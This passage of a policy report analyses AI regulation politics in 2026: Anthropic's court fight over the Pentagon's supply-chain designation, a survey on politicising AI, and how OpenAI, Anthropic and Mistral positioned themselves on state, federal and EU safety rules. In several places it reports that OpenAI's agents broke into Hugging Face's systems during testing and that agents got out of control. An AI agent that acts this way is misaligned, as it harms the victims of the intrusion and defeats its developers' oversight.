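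So far, the combination has been more useful for blocking proposals than for writing rules. Leicht points to the campaigns against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which united Nashville musicians with people who feared human extinction. They only had to agree that they opposed the moratorium, and they had much less in common once the debate turned to what Congress should do instead. A better test of whether opposition to data centres helps AI safety would be whether residents' groups support a bill that makes new construction depend on safety tests. If those groups accepted cheaper electricity and dropped the demand for tests, concern about electricity prices would have displaced concern about AI safety.

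### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic usually appears in these disputes as a powerful company facing weaker critics, but it was the weaker party in its dispute with the Pentagon, despite having leading models and plenty of money. The Pentagon was a customer that could also exclude Anthropic from an entire market, and Anthropic had few allies in the White House.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The contract talks that followed were private, but The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of them. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available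 for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The department denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News's *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But it rejected a private supplier's right to decide how the military could use a lawful tool. The argument was therefore largely about who should set the limits, which is a strange question to settle for a whole country through a contract negotiation.

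Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 27 February to accept the department's terms. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). According to Outlook Business's *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, he disclosed that officials had threatened to call the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to remove Claude's safeguards.

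The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The order covered more than the disputed contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military". The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter applied only to the use of Claude in work for the department, and that Anthropic would go to court.

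Schattschneider's theory fits Anthropic's behaviour well. The company was losing in private, so it appealed to the public and then to judges who could overrule its opponent. The theory explains the government's behaviour less well. As the stronger party, the government could have kept the dispute small by quietly buying a different model, but the president attacked Anthropic on social media as a "radical left, woke company". Publicity made sense as a warning to other contractors, who could learn from the punishment only if they heard about it.

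#### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two different laws. It won the first in August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that an internal department memorandum cited the company's engagement with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. In Lin's view, the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also found the government's reasoning inconsistent because Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology only days before declaring it a danger.

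In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in the second case. The rulings differed mostly because the statutes differ, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The law in Judge Lin's case concerns risks from an "adversary", while the other covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered lawful. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

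The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic was punished for going public. Judge Lin thought that the company's statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The appeals court found that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, and that its advocacy played no part. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic would have faced that exclusion even if Amodei had said nothing. If Judge Lin is closer to the truth, Anthropic, the weaker party, suffered heavily for enlarging the dispute, and other companies may prefer to give way quietly.

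The case drew a wide range of supporters. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed an *Unopposed Motion* (2026) in March to join on Anthropic's side. The D.C. Circuit's order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists former heads of the armed services and retired officers among the outside groups that submitted briefs. Industry trade associations (2026) also supported Anthropic. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians backed its request for a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

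These groups joined for different reasons. Civil-liberties lawyers care about surveillance and free speech. A trade association has to consider what the government might do to its other members, many of which may have no view on autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, took advantage of the break. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) reported that OpenAI soon reached an agreement for classified work, apparently to replace Claude. OpenAI said its agreement also barred mass domestic surveillance, but Vox thought it would still allow the government to analyse data collected in bulk on Americans.

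#### What Anthropic gained by going public

Judge Lin's ruling removed the broad ban, but the department could still exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the second law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case under that law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

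Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars. No court has confirmed that figure, and the loss didn't stop Anthropic from selling shares to the public on 19 November in one of the largest listings ever. A smaller company with one large government contract might not have survived a comparable loss. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

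The public fight has settled very little about whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or let it choose targets. The two courts interpreted procurement laws and the First Amendment. Neither had to decide that question, so neither limited what the department may do with another company's model. The dispute moved from the uses of AI to the treatment of Anthropic, much as Schattschneider warned that a new conflict can displace the one that started it.

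### An experiment on politicising AI

Supporters of enlargement assume that political attention makes people act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin, an economic research institute, published the study.

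The researchers randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or to a control group that read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs, higher productivity, and policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

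In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these shares as follows:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 percentage points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

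The balanced statement made people more likely to want government action but less likely to ask for it. The results were similar in all three countries, despite their different institutions. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians have good reason to hesitate before making AI a central issue, because voters do little in response.

The study's findings are better for safety campaigners than its subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, suggests. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what campaigners would say, raised demand for intervention without significantly reducing willingness to sign. The optimistic statement, by contrast, cut support for the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points. Developers may therefore gain more from this finding than their opponents do. If a hopeful speech about AI makes worried people slightly less likely to act, a company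 can join a public debate to calm it.

All these effects were small and didn't last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies people wanted. About 43 per cent of the whole sample had said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent did so on the website. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the fall in mobilisation refers only to what people said they would do.

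The statements also concerned jobs rather than catastrophic accidents, and came from a fictional politician. Real campaigns repeat a message for months through people whom voters already like or dislike. The survey also predated the intrusions of 2026, so readers had fewer concrete events to connect with a warning. It is good evidence that a single speech about AI and jobs doesn't mobilise people, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a year of incidents and hearings.

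### When public pressure gets results

Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes that had already begun, in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. They found the cases through a database of AI incidents, earlier studies and news reports, then traced what each side did and how each case ended.

Companies and public bodies usually resisted. Some denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Others disputed the harm, claimed that a law didn't apply to them, or refused to reveal how a system worked. Still others made small concessions and delayed the rest.

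Visible coalitions helped in many cases but often failed on their own. The researchers identified four other influences on the outcome:

- whether people could show a tangible harm and trace it to somebody
- whether the organisation had a cheap alternative to the system
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a decision
- whether campaigners connected a single case to a wider pattern

Four disputes ended within the same year because several of these conditions held at once. In one, British students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that had lowered their predicted exam grades. They could see the harm in their results, they knew who had caused it, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead.

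Campaigners against catastrophic risk have lacked nearly all of these conditions. Pi and colleagues included the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. It attracted enormous publicity but failed, because publicity could not make up for the missing conditions. The harm lay in the future, people disagreed about who would cause it, and the demand threatened the industry's whole commercial direction.

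The incidents of 2026 met some of the conditions that should help campaigners win new rules. Hugging Face was a real victim, OpenAI accepted that its agents were probably responsible, and better isolation of test systems is fairly cheap. Campaigners should therefore find it easier to win rules about how developers run their tests than a general pause. They should also expect to keep working after they win. Disabled people in Idaho challenged the formula that set their care budgets, and in 2017 a court required the state to replace it. Fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho had still not fully done so.

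The 43 cases can't show how much going public improved anyone's chances of success, because the researchers could study only disputes that had left a public record. A proper comparison would also need similar disputes that stayed private, including those in which a company gave its critics what they wanted after one meeting.

### The argument for keeping safety policy quiet

Even a successful campaign may produce a bad law. Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes politically prominent, policy depends more on the public mood than on its merits. If unemployment rises for an unrelated reason, voters may blame AI, and politicians will tie the technology to causes they already support, such as opposing large corporations. He says that seeking public attention raises volatility, which can be sensible for someone who thinks the present course is disastrous but is risky for everyone else.

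Leicht thinks some AI policies need public attention. He argues that large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs could never pass without public pressure, so its supporters should have good proposals ready for when the public becomes interested. He treats frontier safety rules differently because he thinks they need precision. A clumsy rule might push developers to use their best models internally instead of releasing them, and outsiders would then know even less about those models. Leicht would prefer industry and safety advocates to agree on such rules before the public takes much interest. He suggests that both sides spend their political money persuading candidates to talk about something else.

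His essay relies on examples and does not systematically compare laws made in public with laws made in private. Quiet policymaking can also produce imprecise rules, such as when a lobbyist deletes "or could have caused" from an incident-reporting clause, and publicity is one of the few things that might prevent this.

Leicht says the democratic objection troubles him, but he answers that elected representatives may reasonably try to find a solution first and let voters judge the result. That depends on voters being able to see the result, so it works poorly for an arrangement such as the government's framework for testing new models, which was still secret in September.

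Another difficulty is that developers may compromise only because their opponents could go public. Leicht partly accepts this, warning companies that refusing every compromise will push moderate advocates towards populist allies. He wants both sides to treat that prospect as a reason to settle early. But if safety groups promised never to use publicity, developers would have less reason to offer them anything. Advocates who follow Leicht's advice therefore need members, donors and press contacts, and must occasionally use them to keep the threat of going public credible.

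## Which developers ask for binding rules, and why

Some developers have asked for binding rules, although safety groups threaten to go public partly because they expect developers to resist them. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were urging the federal government to adopt such rules. Critics suspect the companies of trying to burden competitors, or to replace tougher state laws with a weak federal one. The companies say the risks have grown. Their requests on particular bills, and the timing of those requests, help show which account is closer to the truth.

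### Positions on the state bills

State legislatures wrote the first American bills detailed enough for companies to take a clear position on.

| Bill | What it requires |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models that cost over 100 million dollars to train would have needed safety plans, a way to shut the model down and outside audits. The state could have sued over catastrophic harm. |
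| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers with at least 500 million dollars in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Companies must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027. |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers must disclose their safety procedures, much as in California and New York. They also face safety audits. |
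| California SB 813 (2026) | The state will designate independent organisations that can assess AI systems. Developers may choose whether to use one. |
| California AB 1405 (2026) | From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must register. Auditors must be independent of the companies they check. |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it applied strict standards based on model size without adequately considering where the systems were used, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He signed the later California bills, and the two from 2026 regulate auditors more than developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither requires developers to be audited, though an audit can help reduce their liability for harm.

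| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Support if amended, then cautious approval | Meta and the investor Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Google asked for large changes. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. |
| SB 53 | Tried to narrow it in 2025, asked for a stricter version in 2026 | Supported before the final vote | Andreessen Horowitz objected to a state setting national rules. Meta called the signed law a positive step. |
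| RAISE Act | Supported | No official position in June 2025, later support | A partner at Andreessen Horowitz attacked it. |
| SB 315 | Supported | Supported | |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Supported after the legislature had passed them | | The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both. |

Google, Meta and xAI are missing from several rows. Large technology companies often let their trade associations raise objections for them, so a company's silence may mean agreement, indifference or opposition expressed through an association.

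In 2024, OpenAI supported regulation in principle but opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made changes, such as dropping a proposed state agency and limiting penalties against companies whose models had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes it requested, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Anthropic's conditional support weakened the bill but also made it easier to defend.

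In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to avoid duplicating requirements that developers already met elsewhere. The company had just said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and had agreed to federal testing. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The letter did not formally oppose SB 53, which is consistent with Jason Kwon's claim that OpenAI had only commented on the bill. But the bill would have added little if developers could satisfy it with promises they had already made. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI as having lobbied against the bill.

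Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a few days before the final vote. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes the company as preferring federal rules but being unwilling to wait for "consensus in Washington". In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly worried that the RAISE Act was too broad, but Amodei later wrote that the company had helped to pass it.

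OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day Newsom signed them, which was too late to influence the legislature's votes. Its August request about SB 53 is better evidence of a change of mind, because OpenAI asked for duties that the law did not contain. It wanted California to set stricter cybersecurity requirements and to make developers monitor new models for incidents such as break-ins during training and testing.

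### What OpenAI wanted Congress to require

On the day of those endorsements, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In 2025 the company had proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025).

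Lehane wanted the law to cover common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development and reached protected information, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly. The law would also require developers to monitor models for behaviour that violated human intentions, and to show that their safeguards worked. Most of this builds on OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), released in June, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

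These rules would apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories." Lehane excluded start-ups and researchers far from the frontier, and did not want safety law to become a way to restrict models that anyone can download.

OpenAI left some important decisions to developers for now. It planned to build monitoring standards with other companies without waiting for government, and to slow or stop its work under its own safety framework. Lehane wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he did not name an agency with the power to block a model. He also did not endorse a particular federal bill, although he expected OpenAI to support one that "materially raises the safety bar".

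The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compares the proposal to European rules that Brussels had just agreed to scale back and that OpenAI had lobbied to narrow in 2022.

### What Amodei wanted governments to require

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei moved from supporting disclosure to supporting stronger rules. He argued that transparency had been the right request while nobody knew which dangers would appear first, because a detailed law written in 2023 might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thought some risks were definite enough to test for, and compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval before they carry passengers.

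His June proposal would require outside tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. The plan has three parts, which differ in how much a company can do alone:

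- Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

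The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's view that the best way to slow development was regulation "that targets all US frontier AI companies", since it would also bind companies unwilling to slow down. But he expected laws to take time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his suggestion that companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

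Altman agreed that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei published a more detailed outline on 30 November. The table compares it with OpenAI's September proposal, using details from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

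| Subject | OpenAI, September 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Common tests and independent assessment, by law | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, by law |
| Evaluators inside the company | Voluntary promise | By law for all frontier developers, already under way at Anthropic |
| AI that helps to build better AI | Shared measures of progress, by law | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help to improve later ones, by law; a trial of 14 days at Anthropic |
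| Stopping a model | Shared standards for when to slow or stop, with no blocking agency named | Power to block training or use if safeguards fall behind abilities |

### Raising rivals' costs

The economist Bruce Yandle described how a business can profit from a rule that other people support on principle. He called the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could please the bootleggers while defending the laws on moral grounds.

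Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to Amodei, except that in his case "the preacher and the bootlegger are one and the same". On this reading, Anthropic bears the expense of hiring evaluators, which its competitors can avoid unless the government requires them to hire evaluators too.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted by Gold in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). In a public statement that month, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming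 them would make no sense.

The exemption matters because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a safety law costs any developer 15 million dollars a year, whatever its size. The figures are invented:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with a 500-million-dollar threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 million dollars | 5% of revenue | Nothing |
| Medium | 600 million dollars | 2.5% of revenue | 2.5% of revenue |
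| Large | 30 billion dollars | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |

Without the exemption, the small firm's burden is 100 times heavier than the large firm's, relative to revenue. The exemption reverses this, putting the large firm at a slight disadvantage to the small one. The medium firm still suffers, and it may be the competitor the large firm fears most.

The threshold also discourages firms from growing just past it. A firm with 490 million dollars in revenue and a 20 per cent profit margin earns 98 million. If its revenue rises to 520 million, it earns 104 million before the new cost and 89 million after it. Its revenue has to reach 565 million before its profit returns to 98 million.

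OpenAI and Anthropic have supported exemptions for smaller developers in their published proposals, whereas a company that mainly wanted to hurt smaller rivals would probably oppose such exemptions or try to narrow them. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

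Exemptions for smaller firms may work less well in practice. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the costs. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warned that a fixed threshold for advanced models eventually covers smaller firms, because models at the frontier today soon become ordinary. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's additions to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established developers if the rules later spread to more companies, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

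A revenue threshold that suits a disclosure law may be far too low for a law that requires evaluators inside a company. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years for evaluation. That is 200 million a year, or a third of the medium firm's revenue and less than 1 per cent of the large firm's. A law need not require such an expensive arrangement, but a legislator who copied SB 53's 500-million-dollar threshold would have to consider the price.

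The theory also predicts that companies will ask the state to require safeguards they have already adopted. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack and then asked California to require monitoring. The new safeguards had taken up research time and computing power, so a rule would place a similar burden on competitors that had not yet adopted them. But a company that sincerely thought monitoring was necessary would make the same request, and would have the experience to recommend it.

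Export controls fit the accusation better than most of the safety proposals. Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to block remote access to data centres from there. These measures would directly restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors and, unlike a testing law, would mainly burden others rather than Anthropic. He argues that a larger American lead would let American companies proceed more carefully, which may be true.

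### A level field for companies that accept the risk

A developer can also want a binding rule because it would lose business by acting alone, as in the choice model discussed earlier. Such a company should ask for legal requirements that go beyond what it does voluntarily, and it should accept duties that burden it as much as its competitors.

Amodei's proposed waiting period fits both predictions. Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own but wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The wait would also slow down whichever developer had the best model, because the developer couldn't use that model for research on its successors during it. This would be a strange choice for a leading company that wanted only to slow down the firms behind it.

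Competition law gives companies another reason to want government involvement. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court might treat a private agreement among developers to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, even if they had good safety reasons. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, but negotiating a shared pace of development with them would be legally risky.

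Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption to allow such coordination. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by setting the limit itself and applying it to every developer above a certain level, including any that did not want to negotiate.

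A developer risks little by asking for a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass. But Anthropic has also voluntarily postponed the main training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. InfoCom reports that more than 100 additional employees were due to join the safety effort. These steps make it less plausible that Anthropic is only posturing, but they don't show that it would accept every detail of a binding rule.

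### Reputation with staff and customers

Safety can help a developer recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that similar pressure sometimes comes from customers and the press. He calls the result a "race to the top".

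A company motivated mainly by reputation is likely to publicise its support for rules and choose proposals that outsiders can easily recognise as responsible. It is likely to take less care over a bill's wording, which few people will read. It may also ask for stricter rules in public than in private.

The timing of OpenAI's requests fits this explanation. It asked for a stricter SB 53 about a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it needed to reassure regulators and investors. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also connects the September call to incidents in which agents had got out of control. But the timing would also fit if OpenAI had learned something alarming from the attack.

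Anthropic also faced pressure from staff. The September agreement among chief executives followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of the danger to humanity. A company may adopt a position to keep such employees, then find the position hard to abandon because they will notice. Reputation can therefore make a company's support for a law more reliable, even if concern for safety was not the original motive.

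In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions the recruiting story because he suspects that some applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Competitors would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own, so readers may learn little about how the company makes decisions from a document that satisfies a disclosure law.

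### Trading modest rules for preemption

A developer may accept a federal law to escape stricter or more varied state laws. Brennan and colleagues warned of this in June 2025, when Amodei was publicly opposing a ban on state AI regulation. They feared that Congress would require basic disclosures and forbid states to add anything stronger. They cited Washington State's facial recognition law as a precedent. That law passed with Microsoft's support and provided for optional audits, when many campaigners wanted a ban on police use.

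If this is the motive, a company would probably make overriding state law a central part of any deal and accept weak duties in return. It would probably have little interest in a federal law that lets states go further.

Anthropic's draft federal bill provides some evidence for this explanation. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress. The bill would require tests, public reports and outside evaluation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that it would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

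It is doubtful that the draft was strong enough to justify the exchange. The government could stop a model only if the model was foreseeably and imminently likely to cause a disaster, which the draft defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to act, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

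Legal analyst Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House. The draft gave regulators almost no power to write further rules, though it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. Bullock also saw a reason to limit the shutdown power, since a president who disliked a particular developer might abuse it. His comments appear in Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, whose title expresses Mowshowitz's own view.

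Anthropic had recently experienced that risk. The government had barred it from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The company therefore had a strong interest in having a judge review the administration's actions against it, whatever it thought about state law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said some members of Congress would not pass a law that left state regulation unconstrained, so the company had to address their concerns. He promised to revise the preemption clause and reconsider the damage threshold, which came from California law. The draft left out the new ideas about pacing, he said, because Anthropic was still working out how to turn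 them into legislation.

Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' existing liability for harm. The November position counts against the idea that Anthropic was mainly seeking preemption. But public criticism came between the two documents, so it is hard to know whether Amodei was explaining what the company had always wanted or correcting what its lobbyists had offered.

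OpenAI has given preemption a friendlier name, "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane uses the term to describe states adopting similar safeguards and preparing the way for a national standard. In September he added that harmonisation should not freeze requirements in place. The useful test will be whether OpenAI supports a strong federal bill that lets California keep stricter rules.

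### Anthropic's growth as a test

If Schattschneider's claim about losing firms also explains why developers ask for safety rules, a developer should become less interested in those rules as it catches up with its competitors.

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1 billion a year in early 2025 to a level comparable with OpenAI's in 2026. Over the same period, it asked for stricter rules. In 2025 it mostly supported disclosure, and by June 2026 it wanted binding tests and a power to block models. The October draft was a partial retreat, but it still went beyond the disclosure rules of 2025. By November, Anthropic wanted legal limits on the pace of development.

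Anthropic already favoured regulation when it was much smaller, which is a problem for critics who say it came to support regulation only once it was large. Saanya Ojha observes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was ahead, when Anthropic was catching up and when Anthropic was leading. This history doesn't fit the familiar pattern described in the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), in which young industries oppose rules, grow, and then use rules to keep others out.

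Anthropic also defended state regulation when doing so angered White House officials. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the company lobbied against federal preemption in May 2025, while other technology executives were trying to please those officials. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

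OpenAI and Anthropic both became more favourable to rules, even though OpenAI's competitive position weakened while Anthropic's improved. OpenAI was the clear leader in early 2025 but had a rival of similar size by 2026. Its shrinking lead could explain its shift, but if market position were the only cause, Anthropic should have become less favourable. More capable models and the summer's incidents affected both companies, so they explain the shared change better.

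Political access gives Schattschneider's theory more support. Anthropic had little influence in the White House in 2026. A law passed by Congress could protect it from an unfriendly administration, and Anthropic's October draft would have done this quite directly. But OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, also asked Congress for mandatory rules. Poor access may explain some of what Anthropic put in its draft, but not why both companies wanted a law.

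### Mistral's opposition in Brussels

The French developer Mistral did not welcome strict duties for the largest models when the European Union was finishing its AI Act in late 2023. Mistral was a few months old, with far less money than OpenAI or Google and less capable models. Its position is evidence against the idea that weaker developers want binding safety rules.

Mistral AI opposed binding rules in the EU AI Act for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products and their uses instead. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position, proposing codes of conduct for foundation models in place of direct legal duties. The final Act still included binding duties.

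Mistral turned to the French government for help, as Schattschneider would expect of a firm behind its rivals, but it wanted protection from a rule. It had good access to the government through its adviser Cédric O, a former minister. A weak market position and strong political connections can therefore lead a developer to fight regulation.

The cost example helps explain why. Mistral expected to grow into the category the EU was regulating, so an exemption for small firms would have protected it only until it outgrew the exemption. It would then have faced much the same fixed costs as OpenAI, with far less revenue to pay them. A start-up that hopes to overtake the leaders therefore has reason to oppose such a rule from the beginning, even though one that never intends to train a frontier model can ignore it.

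## State law, federal preemption and the choice of arena

Mistral turned to the French government when it was losing at the EU level, and American developers have a similar choice between the federal government and the states. Each level of government has its own voters, officials and lobbyists, so moving a decision between levels changes who takes part. Congress can move a decision to the federal level by preempting state law, and parts of the AI industry have repeatedly asked it to do so since 2025.

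### Why a bigger audience can make fewer decisions

Schattschneider expected national politics to widen a dispute, and in one way it does. A voter in Ohio uses the same models as a voter in California and has no say in California's laws, but both have a representative in Congress.

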